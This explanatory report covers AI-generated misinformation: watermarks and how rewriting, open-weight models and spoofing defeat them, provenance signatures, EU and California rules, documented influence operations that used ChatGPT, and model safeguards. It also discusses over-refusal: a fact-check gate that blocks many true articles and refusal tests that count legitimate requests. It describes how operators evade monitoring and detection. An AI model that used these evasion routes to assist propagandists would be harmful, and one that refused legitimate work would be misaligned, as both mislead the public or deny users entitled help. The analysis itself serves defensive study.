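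Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark is sparser in factual passages, and news contains many names, dates, figures and quotations that an accurate report has to get right. A fabricated story might carry a slightly stronger signal than a true one of the same length, because a model inventing a witness can choose from thousands of names. This is speculation, and the effect is probably too small to use for detecting falsehood.

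The watermark signal may also weaken as models improve. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can reduce variety further.

### Where watermarks fail

Rewriting weakens a watermark because the marked model did not generate the new words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that removing their stricter watermark from a long text requires changing at least about a quarter of the tokens. Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite, and argues that one could question whether a completely rewritten text is still AI-generated. That may be fair when a person rewrites an essay by hand, but it is less reassuring when another program does the rewriting.

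Open-weight models pose a more basic problem. The software that picks the tokens adds the watermark, and whoever runs a downloaded model controls that software. A company can release an open-weight model with watermarking built in, but it cannot stop users from turning it off.

Watermarks may therefore be least common in text from the models most useful to propagandists. In Quelle and colleagues' test, the Claude models complied with far fewer requests to promote state-linked claims than the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick did. Gemini is an exception, because Google pioneered watermarking but its model complied with most of the requests.

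Watermarking also depends on companies taking part. Each uses its own key, so the detector for Claude cannot recognise text from Gemini. An editor with a suspicious article would have to try one detector after another, and each would add to the risk of a false positive. If ten companies each ran a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, and the errors were independent, almost 10% of human articles would set off at least one of them. The companies would need much stricter thresholds or a shared system.

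A watermark can also point to the wrong author. In an attack called "spoofing", someone makes text appear to carry the watermark of a model that did not write it. Dathathri and colleagues list this among the attacks researchers are still studying. A forger could use it to discredit a genuine document or blame a particular company for a hoax. Accidental matches are a smaller worry. United Nations University argues that they are less likely than people tend to assume, because watermarked text is a small part of everything a model could plausibly write.

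Even a genuine watermark can mislead people about authorship. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate their own press releases could end up with watermarked documents. Anthropic's explanation suggests that this is much more likely for translation than for tidying, because Claude chooses every word of a translation but only a few words of a proofread text, perhaps too few for the watermark to be detected.

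Claude's translation of a rumour written by a person would therefore carry the watermark, even though Pangram would probably classify it as human-written. Both results are defensible because Pangram's makers and Anthropic are answering different questions about who wrote the text.

### Signed records

Images and other files can carry a signed record of their origin. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and it is used by camera makers, photo-editing software and AI companies. The camera or program adds a record to the file that describes how it made or changed the content and includes a digital fingerprint of that content. It then signs the record with a private cryptographic key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later alters the content without updating the record, the fingerprint no longer matches.

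A valid signature is much stronger evidence than a watermark because it doesn't rely on a statistical threshold. But the record is easy to lose because it is attached to the file rather than embedded in the content. A screenshot doesn't include it, and converting or re-saving the file can remove it. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, notes that the European code of practice on AI-generated content partly addresses this problem. Companies that sign the code agree to preserve existing records, as far as technically feasible, when their AI systems transform a file.

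Signed records are poorly suited to text because they are attached to the file, so they are lost when someone copies three paragraphs from a document into a social media post. A watermark is in the wording itself, so it is at least copied with the text. Signed records could still help with complete documents, such as a supposedly leaked government memo, if people share the original file.

News organisations can also use signed records to authenticate genuine reporting. Honest publishers want to keep these signatures because they prove where a story came from, unlike marks that reveal AI, which propagandists want to remove. A chatbot once attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to Le Point. If the magazine signed everything it published, software could detect that this story had no valid signature.

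However, a signature shows who published a story, not whether it is true. The Telegraph ran the false report about a Chinese cargo plane entering Iran, and signing it would not have made it true. Authentication could also harm honest publishers that don't use it. If readers learned to distrust unsigned news, they would find a small local paper without the software as suspicious as a fake one. Most text would also lose its signature as soon as someone quoted it.

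### The law in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gives separate duties to "providers", which supply AI systems, and "deployers", which use them. Providers must mark generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read, and must make the marks detectable. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market, which the EU had given four extra months. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

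The duty does not apply to AI that only helps with standard editing or does not substantially change the user's input. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) says that a mixture of human and machine writing still counts as AI-generated content, but source code and very short outputs, such as single words and image captions, do not.

Companies can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic puts the number of signatories at around 190. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the code expects at least two layers of marking for most content, because no single technique is good enough. When text is pasted into a web page, the watermark may be the only layer left. PLMJ, another law firm, reports that the code requires detection tools to be generally free, but lists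 watermark detection in free-form text among the less reliable mechanisms.

The code exempts texts of fewer than 200 tokens. According to Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, watermarking reduces writing quality only in very short texts, and the drafters discussed this threshold with major providers (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). The threshold makes technical sense, but it excludes many of the social media posts that influence campaigns rely on.

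Deployers have a narrower duty to tell readers when text published to inform the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains that this duty does not apply if the text has had genuine human review or editorial control and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* adds that news media that sign the code may rely on their existing editorial procedures for this. A European newspaper could therefore publish an AI-generated article without a label after an editor had reviewed it, though the text might still carry a watermark.

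California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week as the European rules. It requires the makers of widely used AI systems to put hidden marks in the images, video and audio those systems generate, and to offer a free tool for detecting them, but it does not cover text.

| Rule | Who must act | Does it cover text? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, marking duty | Providers of generative AI | Yes, though the code of practice exempts texts under 200 tokens |
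| EU AI Act, disclosure duty | Organisations that publish the content | Yes, on matters of public interest and without human editorial review |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Makers of widely used generators | No, only images, video and audio |

Although the rule is European, Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide because it does not yet have a lasting way to limit the watermark to one region.

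### What a mark could prove about misinformation

A watermark can show that a model probably helped write a text, which is useful to a website that requires its reporters to write everything themselves. But it cannot distinguish honest uses from dishonest ones. If a charity uses Claude to translate flood warnings and a fraudster uses it to write a fake warning, both will publish watermarked text.

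Whether a mark should make an editor more suspicious depends on how common marks are in true and false articles. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 articles are false, and that 40% of the false ones and 20% of the true ones carry a mark. Then 40 false articles and 180 true ones would be marked, so a marked article would have an 18% chance of being false, compared with 10% for articles in general. That may justify a closer look, but most marked articles would still be true.

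Now suppose that people who spread falsehoods learn to avoid marked models, so that only 10% of the false articles carry a mark. The editor would see marks on ten false articles and 180 true ones. The chance that a marked article is false would fall to about 5%, compared with about 11% for an unmarked article. A mark would then be weak evidence that an article is true, and an editor who treated it as a warning would do worse than one who ignored it.

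These figures are invented, but deceivers have more reason than honest writers to avoid marks, and the law does little to stop them from using an open-weight model at home. Visible labels could also hurt honest publishers. Uuk cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know something is AI-generated. If so, labels would reduce the audience for accurate machine-written news but not for unmarked falsehoods.

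Anthropic's watermark contains no information about the user, so it can't by itself show that a group of accounts belongs to one campaign. An operator who runs a hundred accounts probably uses the same model for all of them, but a hundred marked posts could also come from a hundred people who asked Claude to improve their English.

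## From demonstrations to real campaigns

The argument from a successful red-team demonstration to real harm needs five premises:

1. Language models can write convincing falsehoods.
2. They do this more cheaply or better than propagandists' existing methods.
3. The text reaches people.
4. It changes what those people believe or do.
5. Nobody catches the operation in time.

The experiments with readers and the compliance tests support the first premise well. GPT-3's propaganda changed opinions almost as much as real propaganda did, and several leading models of 2026 still complied with most requests to promote state-linked claims. The other four premises depend on what propagandists, publishers and investigators do, so the evidence for them has to come largely from real operations.

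### What a model saves

Before language models, large influence operations needed a lot of staff. Williams and colleagues describe the Russian operation around the 2016 US election, in which a team of 400 at the Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its height. The operation reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook, though researchers still disagree about its effect.

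Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated how much of this labour a model could save. Job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations suggested wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour, which gives an average cost of 44 cents a post. Musser assumed that a model would write the posts and a person would check each one. This is cheaper than having the person write them if

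$$\left(\frac{w}{\alpha L} + c\right)\frac{1}{p} \;<\; \frac{w}{L}$$

Here $w$ is the hourly wage, $L$ is the number of posts a person can write in an hour, and $\alpha$ is how many times faster it is to check a post than to write one. The cost of running the model is $c$ per post, and $p$ is the share of its posts that are good enough to use.

Suppose a propagandist earns $6 an hour and writes 15 posts an hour, so each post costs 40 cents. If checking a model's draft is six times as fast as writing a post, and the model costs one cent per draft, each checked draft costs about 7.7 cents. A usable post then costs about 31 cents if a quarter of the drafts are usable, and about 10 cents if three quarters are.

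Musser repeated the calculation with thousands of random combinations of wages and speeds. On average, a model became worthwhile once 25% of its posts were usable. With 75% usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

That is not much money for a government, and it covers only the writing. Musser notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more. The figures date from 2023 and are based on a person reading everything. If an operator trusted the model enough to skip that step, the cost per post would fall to between 0.05 cents and about 2 cents.

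The larger effect may be on who can afford to run an operation. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) quotes C. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the detection firm Alethea, who thinks generative AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell influence operations. One possible example is Stop News, an operation that promoted an outlet called Newstop Africa. Its operators also used ChatGPT to make advertisements for Russian companies, including ones for unlicensed online gambling. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) concludes that this mix of work is consistent with a company that runs covert operations for hire.

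### A propaganda site before and after AI

The best measurement of what a model changed in practice comes from DCWeekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. Its journalists were fictional. Until 20 September 2023, it copied articles word for word, mainly from the far-right American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced mentions of the source with its own name. It then began using a model to rewrite articles, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. The date is known because the operators accidentally published some of the model's notes. One of the first rewritten articles included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

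*Generative propaganda* compares 22,889 articles that the site posted between April and November 2023. After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day and covered a wider range of topics, with more about guns, crime and international news. The increase in coverage of guns and crime remained after the researchers accounted for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

To test whether the articles had become less convincing, the researchers took ten articles about the Ukraine war from each period and showed them to American adults. The final analysis included 880 people. Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement with their main point. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

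This is good evidence that the operators got more articles without losing quality. It is weaker evidence that the model caused the increase. The researchers had no comparable site that did without AI, and they acknowledge that other things may have changed inside the operation. Output had also dropped sharply in the two months before the switch, which may mean that the operators were reorganising. (The figure of 2.4 uses the busier period before that drop, so the slump does not inflate it.)

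The model also cannot have saved the operators much work on writing, because copying an article takes almost no work. It gave them text that a search engine could not match to an original, and it added a slant. Leaked notes show instructions to favour Republicans or to sound cynical about NATO. By rewriting articles this way, the operators could use mainstream reports that did not already have the tone they wanted. They also had a model score articles for importance, probably to help choose which ones to rewrite.

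Most of these articles were ordinary news, published to make the site look like a newspaper. Its real purpose was to launder more than a dozen invented stories, largely about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. The study measures how AI affected the ordinary articles, which leaves open how much those articles contributed to the spread of the yacht story.

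### Counting machine-written news sites

DCWeekly now has thousands of imitators, though most are run for advertising money. When NewsGuard first counted news sites written by AI, it found 49 in seven languages, according to iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites*. By March 2026 it had found 3,006 in 16 languages.

*Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, includes a site only if it meets four conditions. A substantial part of its content must come from AI, and there must be strong evidence that nobody properly supervises that content. The site must also look like the work of human journalists and not clearly disclose that it isn't.

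NewsGuard (2026) reported that the total had more than doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. These figures imply a sudden acceleration, because even 300 a month for a full year would add 3,600 sites, more than NewsGuard's entire list. Some of the acceleration is probably real, but NewsGuard had also just adopted Pangram's detector to search for such sites, which would help it find more. NewsGuard announced the figures when it launched a paid service based on them.

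The list is a poor measure of influence, because it counts sites rather than readers. NewsGuard links 358 of the 3,006 sites, about 12%, to the pro-Russian operation Storm-1516. But a site run for profit can also spread political falsehoods. CitizenWatchReport, for example, falsely claimed that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. Russian state media picked up the story, and it then spread to large American social media accounts.

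### Reaching an audience

In May 2024, OpenAI published *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), its first report on such operations that had used its models. The subtitle stated that OpenAI's services had brought them "no significant audience increase". Ben Nimmo, an investigator at the company, explained the result in an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public (2024). He said AI helps operators produce more text and translate it better, but doesn't help with their main problem, distribution. He warned that operators without a credible way to put content in front of people are "going to struggle".

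Two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 had found ways to do this. Neither was mainly about the American midterm elections, then less than four weeks away.

The first, which OpenAI named "Bogus Bylines", was the Iranian operation with the seven invented journalists. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish articles on the conflict between the United States and Iran and to help write the emails offering them to editors. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that OpenAI found almost 100 articles, published between July 2025 and October 2026, in about a dozen mostly small or medium-sized outlets. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers.

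That is six or seven articles a month, which one freelance journalist could write, so the model was not especially useful for producing more articles. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who also worked on the DCWeekly study, thinks it was useful for style. He suggests in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled to write English that legitimate outlets would publish.

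Not every article is evidence that the operators fooled an editor. Some are republished copies, and one invented author posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can publish without prior review. The evidence is clearer for Middle East Monitor, a British outlet. It published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to an NBC News count cited by NPR, and has since removed their author pages.

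The same operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian. These attracted few likes, views or replies.

The second operation, "Dark Clark", came from Russia and worked in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Its operators appear to have used an invented woman named Mia Clark to control a "Social Research Center" that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The centre recruited local people who did genuine research, apparently without knowing whom they worked for, and who seem to have written much of what it published. Antoniuk reports that the evidence pointed to an organisation known as Politology or La Compania, which reportedly succeeded the influence operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Wagner mercenary group.

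The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They also had it produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of these circulated online, and at least some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

The operators said in their reports that in May 2026 they had posed as Lima's education authority and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led Ukrainian nationalists before and during the Second World War, and many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one such event took place. A Polish news site then wrote about it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland.

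A fact-checker who examined the Polish report could have confirmed that the school held the event, because the deception was about who had asked for it. The evidence of Russian involvement comes partly from the operators' own reports, and OpenAI found that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Press coverage matching their account makes the Lima story more credible, but it doesn't establish that the email caused the event or that ChatGPT wrote the email.

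OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised in 2020. Category 1 covers operations that stay within one community on one platform. Category 4 requires coverage in established media, Category 5 requires a celebrity or politician to take up the message, and Category 6 covers operations that provoke a policy change or a call for violence. The table gives the ratings for the two October operations and for the International Burke Institute, the fake think tank that OpenAI exposed in August.

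| Activity | Main use of ChatGPT | Category |
|---|---|---|
| "Bogus Bylines", comments | Writing social media comments | 2 |
| International Burke Institute | Writing posts to promote a website | Low 3 |
| "Bogus Bylines", articles | Polishing articles and pitching them to editors | 4 |
| "Dark Clark" | Writing reports to superiors, and some fake documents | 5 |

The activities that relied most on machine-written posts had the smallest reach. The operation that spread furthest made the least public use of the model. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI sees a similar pattern in the 30 operations it has exposed in two and a half years. Those that placed content in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

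The scale records the most prominent place a message reached but not how many people saw or believed it, which is an important limitation. A single politician's response was enough to put "Dark Clark" in Category 5, while the Burke Institute's network stayed in Category 3 even though it included Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

### Changing minds or behaviour

The fourth premise has the least direct evidence outside survey experiments. *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence* cites research that most exposure to disinformation reinforces voters' existing beliefs. It calls the evidence on AI inconclusive. One large study found that messages matched to a reader's psychological profile could be more persuasive, but the DCWeekly study found no increase in persuasiveness. Reinforcing existing beliefs can still matter if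 it makes people more likely to vote, donate or harass someone.

Nobody has measured how any of the operations above affected public opinion. Operators did sometimes deceive a few people who could pass the message on, such as an editor who accepted an article, members of Congress who repeated a story about yachts, and perhaps a head teacher who obeyed an email. The reader experiments don't test this kind of deception. An editor may accept an article without believing its argument, as long as they think the author exists and writes well enough to publish.

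### How investigators find a campaign

Investigators trying to detect a campaign usually start with one suspicious item and look for others that share something with it. The features they can compare depend on where they work.

| Investigator | Evidence available | Evidence usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Requests, login locations and payment details of its own users | Activity on other companies' models; how far the text spread |
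| Social media platform | Accounts that share devices, phone numbers or posting times | What the operators asked a model to write |
| Journalists and outside researchers | Published text, website registrations, shared templates and images | Login and payment records |

A single shared feature may be only weak evidence that sites have the same operator. DCWeekly, for example, used a standard publishing template, as many legitimate sites do. A shared payment card is much stronger evidence, because unrelated people seldom use the same card. Investigators become confident when several unusual features point to the same operator.

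OpenAI followed a trail from machine-written posts to the Burke Institute's website. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian and asked ChatGPT to hide any linguistic signs that they were Russian. One article on the website called Germany's former governing parties "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, and "svetofor" is Russian for "traffic light", so someone had probably machine-translated the article from a Slavic language. One operator had also generated logos for a dozen Telegram channels and kept asking for summaries of their activity in Russian, which connected those channels to the operation.

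A few real people in Israel seem to have represented the institute at conferences, and OpenAI could not determine whether they knew about the Russian operators. The people who worked for Mia Clark apparently did not know about them. An investigator who treated everyone connected to a front organisation as a propagandist would accuse innocent people, so campaign detection has false positives too. Activists who agree to post the same message on the same morning can also look like a covert network.

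NewsGuard uses the authorship detector Pangram to find websites with a large share of machine-written articles, and its analysts then remove the false positives. Judging a whole site this way is more reliable than judging one article, because a site that publishes dozens of articles a day gives the detector plenty of text. But the detector can't show whether the owner wants money or political influence.

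By sharing what they find, companies can also connect cases that they couldn't link from their own records alone. In 2025, Anthropic exposed an operation that had used its models, and its report allowed OpenAI to link the operation to the people behind "A2Z", which OpenAI had disrupted the year before. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) calls this a striking example of how operators move between models.

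### How much they miss

Investigators often find operations late. "Bogus Bylines" had been placing articles for about 15 months when OpenAI announced the bans. Someone registered the Burke Institute's website 18 months before OpenAI exposed it. The BBC and Clemson University exposed DCWeekly in December 2023, two and a half years after the site started in its current form.

Exposure doesn't always end an operation. Within months of the DCWeekly report, several similar sites appeared, posing as newspapers from other American cities. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* lists an operation known as STORM-2035 under "recidivist influence activity". Meanwhile, Axios reported that the Trump administration was dismantling several US government offices that countered foreign disinformation.

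The largest gap is open-weight models. A company can monitor and ban people who use a model on its servers, but not people who have downloaded the model. Musser estimated how much this weakens monitoring. If the only alternative were human writers, a company whose model produced 75% usable output would have to detect misuse in about 4% of outputs to make the model unattractive to a propagandist. If an unmonitored model with 70% usable output were also available, the propagandist would switch to it when monitoring became a nuisance. Over ten million posts, monitoring could then add at most about $740,000 to the propagandist's costs, however good it was.

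Musser thought that many propagandists would prefer convenient tools even when others made more economic sense. The "Dark Clark" operators, for example, wrote confidential reports about their own deceptions on an American company's servers, which Linvill said "helped get them caught", when they could have used a model on their own computer.

We can't safely generalise from OpenAI's 30 cases, because they include only operators it caught using its models, and careless ones are probably overrepresented. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI's February report, adds four covert influence operations, but such reports can't show how many operators use models that OpenAI doesn't run.

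An operation that uses an open-weight model still has to publish something. Platforms can find its accounts, and reporters can look up its invented journalists. Journalists and academics exposed DCWeekly using evidence from the site itself. Using an open-weight model therefore removes one source of evidence, which matters most for small operations that leave few other traces. An operation that reaches tens of millions of people seems much less likely to go unnoticed.

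### Are the fears overblown?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI's effect on misinformation are overblown. They considered three fears: that AI will produce more misinformation, that the misinformation will be of better quality, and that operators will tailor it to individuals. They pointed out that the internet already contains far more misinformation than anyone reads, and that a small minority who seek it out read most of it. Demand limits how much people read, so adding more changes little. They also argued that better quality would matter little because propagandists could already write plausible text when they wanted to. Tailored messages tend to have small effects, and operators must still get people to read them.

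The argument about quantity becomes clearer as a simple product. The number of people misled is roughly

$$M = N \times R \times \Delta$$

where $N$ is the number of false texts, $R$ the average number of readers of each, and $\Delta$ the share of readers whose beliefs change. If people spend a fixed amount of time on such material, multiplying $N$ by 2.4, as DCWeekly did, divides $R$ by 2.4 and leaves $M$ where it was.

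Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University reached a similar conclusion in 2024 after examining 78 uses of AI-generated media in elections around the world. About half were not meant to deceive, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Most of these were images, audio or video, but deceptive text is even easier to produce without AI, since anyone can write a false paragraph.

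The sceptics are persuasive about floods of fake posts. The mass comments from "Bogus Bylines" went almost unread, as they would predict. Their case is weaker when an operation reaches people through an outlet that already has an audience. Middle East Monitor's readers were not looking for Iranian propaganda, and the outlet supplied the distribution that Nimmo had identified as the main difficulty. Better English increased $R$, even though $N$ stayed small. Propagandists did place articles under false names long before language models existed, and OpenAI itself observes that both October operations closely resembled past ones, with AI making some of the work easier.

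Demand may also do little to limit the spread of misinformation when chatbots retrieve it. A chatbot that finds a page from the Pravda network in a data void can repeat the page's claims to people who would never have opened it.

A third reply is that future systems could build their own audience. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes "swarms" of AI agents that work together and adapt to how people behave online. Older bots repeated a message until someone noticed. These agents could instead join a community, take part in its ordinary conversations for months, and introduce a political message once people trusted them. Several seemingly independent agents could also agree with one another to create the impression of a consensus. Swarms would therefore address the distribution problem and deprive investigators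 of the copied text and clumsy phrases they often rely on.

Real operations have tried a simple version of a swarm. "Sneer Review", a Chinese operation that OpenAI disrupted in 2025, used ChatGPT to generate posts and then the replies to them. Connecticut Public (2025) reports that the operation's comments appeared on TikTok, X, Reddit and Facebook in three languages, and that some praised the closure of the US aid agency while others criticised it. A swarm would go much further because its agents would have to respond to real people.

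The swarm argument is a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that the impact isn't predetermined. Its technical assumptions look reasonable in late 2026, when companies already run large teams of agents on long tasks. The social assumptions are less certain. Platforms may remove the accounts, and strangers who agree with each other may not persuade people who can consult friends and newspapers. Those defences are probably weaker in places with few local newspapers or fact-checkers. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) considers the risks for democracy and development in Africa.

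### The cost of general distrust

Machine-written misinformation can also do harm without persuading anyone, if people respond by doubting everything. Williams and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in their experiment. Someone caught in wrongdoing can exploit this doubt by dismissing real evidence as fake, which the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend".

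Warnings about propaganda can add to the problem, because a voter who constantly hears about foreign bots may conclude that the other side's supporters are fake or that the last election was unfair. Operators therefore have an incentive to exaggerate their influence. The "Dark Clark" operators claimed successes that weren't theirs to impress their superiors, and an investigator who repeated those claims would have made the operation look more powerful than it was.

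An accurate report about an operation can have a similar effect. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, probably from China, that posted comments and images claiming that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. OpenAI called the debate legitimate, but it depends on data centres and so has an interest in the outcome. Residents who complain about their bills may now have to prove that they aren't bots, even though whether data centres raise bills doesn't depend on who makes the claim.

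## Safeguards in the model and around it

Investigators usually find a misinformation campaign after it has published something, but a company that runs a language model can act earlier. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a news article falsely saying that Cameroon has closed its borders. The model's training may lead it to refuse. A separate classifier may flag the request before the model receives it. Other software may search the web for evidence of the closure and block the request if it finds none. If the model writes the article anyway, staff who monitor accounts may notice that the same user has requested 50 more.

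### Refusal training

A model trained to refuse harmful requests can draw only on the conversation and its training data. These may be enough to identify a vaccine hoax, but not to check a claim about what Cameroon's government did this morning or to tell what the user will do with the article. A satirist, or a novelist who needs a newspaper front page for a thriller, makes almost the same request as a propagandist. Researchers who build detectors also need false articles. Su and colleagues, for example, could not have shown that classifiers mistake machine style for falsehood if ChatGPT had refused to write any false stories.

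A good test of refusals has to include requests that the model should fulfil. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, such as writing campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In simulated conversations that imitated the steps of an influence operation, Opus responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 90%.

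Outside tests of other Claude models have found worse results. In InfoOps Bench, the models fully complied with fewer than three quarters of the harmless requests, and in a simulated social network they wrote nearly every newly invented falsehood. One likely reason is that Anthropic tests whether Claude follows Anthropic's own policy, probably with requests that clearly comply with or violate it, while outside testers have no reason to avoid unclear cases.

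### A classifier on the input

Meta's Llama Guard is a classifier that labels a request safe or unsafe according to a list of harms. Khan and colleagues ran three generations of it on all 669,280 requests from their worldwide GlobalLies test. The table shows the share each generation flagged as unsafe.

| Language of the request | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard (first version) |
|---|---|---|---|
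| Urdu | 50.3% | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| Arabic | 46.7% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| English | 42.6% | 6.1% | 4.2% |
| Nepali | 42.2% | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| French | 37.8% | 8.3% | 1.5% |
| Turkish | 33.8% | 7.6% | 0.2% |
| Farsi | 31.9% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Igbo | 9.1% | 2.4% | 1.4% |

The third version did much better mainly because Meta had added defamation to the list of harms. Defamation covers an invented quotation from a politician, but not an article falsely claiming that full-time jobs fell throughout Joe Biden's presidency. Many false claims about public health or institutions also fit none of the categories.

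Khan and colleagues conclude that classifiers work less well in languages with little training data. That is a reasonable explanation for Igbo, but it doesn't explain why Llama Guard 3 flagged more requests in Urdu and Arabic than in English. Llama 3.3 fulfilled almost every Nepali request in the human-marked test, so a classifier that flags 42% of such requests would still stop many that the model would not refuse.

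These figures cover only requests for false articles, so they don't show how often Llama Guard 3 would flag a true one. This matters because a true report that a minister took a bribe can have the same wording as an invented one, and a classifier without access to evidence can't tell them apart. If it flags both, it will mostly hinder investigative journalists.

### Checking the facts first

To distinguish true requests from false ones, the system needs evidence. Khan and colleagues built a check with four steps:

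1. A language model turns the request into a short search query.
2. A web search returns the five most relevant pages, and software filters out sources on a list of unreliable ones.
3. A model compares the pages with the request and labels it "factual" or "non-factual".
4. Only requests labelled "factual" go to the model that writes the article.

They tested the check on their false claims and on 400 requests for true articles, drawn from the same fact-checking sources. Without the check, Llama 3.3 wrote nearly all the true articles and most of the false ones. The check cut the number of false articles by up to 53%, but it also made the model refuse to write many of the true ones.

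The check has no label for "not enough evidence", so when five pages neither confirm nor contradict a claim, the model tends to choose "non-factual". Khan and colleagues call this "over-skepticism". It happens most where there is little evidence to find. The check was most accurate on claims about the United States. For several other countries, it worked best in the local language, presumably because local news sites had covered the story. In Igbo, which has few web pages, accuracy was low throughout.

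Refusing true articles is costly because most people who ask for a news article presumably have a true one in mind. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 requests are false, and that the check stops half of the false ones and 30% of the true ones. It would then stop 25 false articles and 285 true ones, so more than nine in ten refusals would be mistakes. (These figures are invented.)

Khan and colleagues nevertheless propose a stricter rule, under which a model would write news only if it could verify the information in reliable sources and cited them. Verified journalists could use a version without this restriction, and would be responsible for catching any invented details.

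The model can apply the rule without guessing anyone's intentions or having seen a hoax before. The rule would also be easy to follow in articles that summarise existing coverage, since these have sources by definition, and the citations would help readers check the articles.

This safeguard would be much harder on original reporting, which nobody else has published. The exception for journalists is meant to solve this, but someone has to decide who is a journalist. A government's register might include the staff of state media and leave out their critics. The Iranian operation invented seven reporters and published almost 100 articles under their names, so a check of published work might have verified them too. A charity announcing its own flood relief would not be exempt. Someone would also have to decide which requests count as news, because satire is intentionally untrue and would fail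 a fact-check.

The burden would also fall unevenly. If evidence is harder to find for true stories from Cameroon than for those from Texas, the rule will block more true stories from Cameroon. Khan and colleagues recognise the underlying problem and write that future safeguards should rely less on external sources, but their own proposal relies on them completely.

A milder rule seems better. The model could refuse when the evidence contradicts the claim. When there is no evidence either way, it could ask the user for a source or write a draft that marks the claim as unconfirmed. This rule would stop fewer false articles, because a propagandist could delete the marking, but it would not treat a lack of coverage as proof of a lie.

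### Monitoring accounts

Account monitoring depends on patterns such as several hundred requests for false articles on the same theme, which reveal much more about the person making them than a single request does. Anthropic uses classifiers to find possible violations of its policies and has a team that investigates coordinated abuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the team disrupted influence operations, among other activities, between December 2025 and August 2026, and that the company used what it learned to strengthen its other safeguards.

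Monitoring hardly affects a novelist who wants one fake front page, but it is more of a problem for honest people who make many requests. Khan and colleagues' experiment required 83,660 requests for false articles in each language, which would look like an enormous propaganda operation on a company's servers. Companies may also restrict large volumes of honest political writing. According to *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026), OpenAI prohibits "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, whether or not the messages are true.

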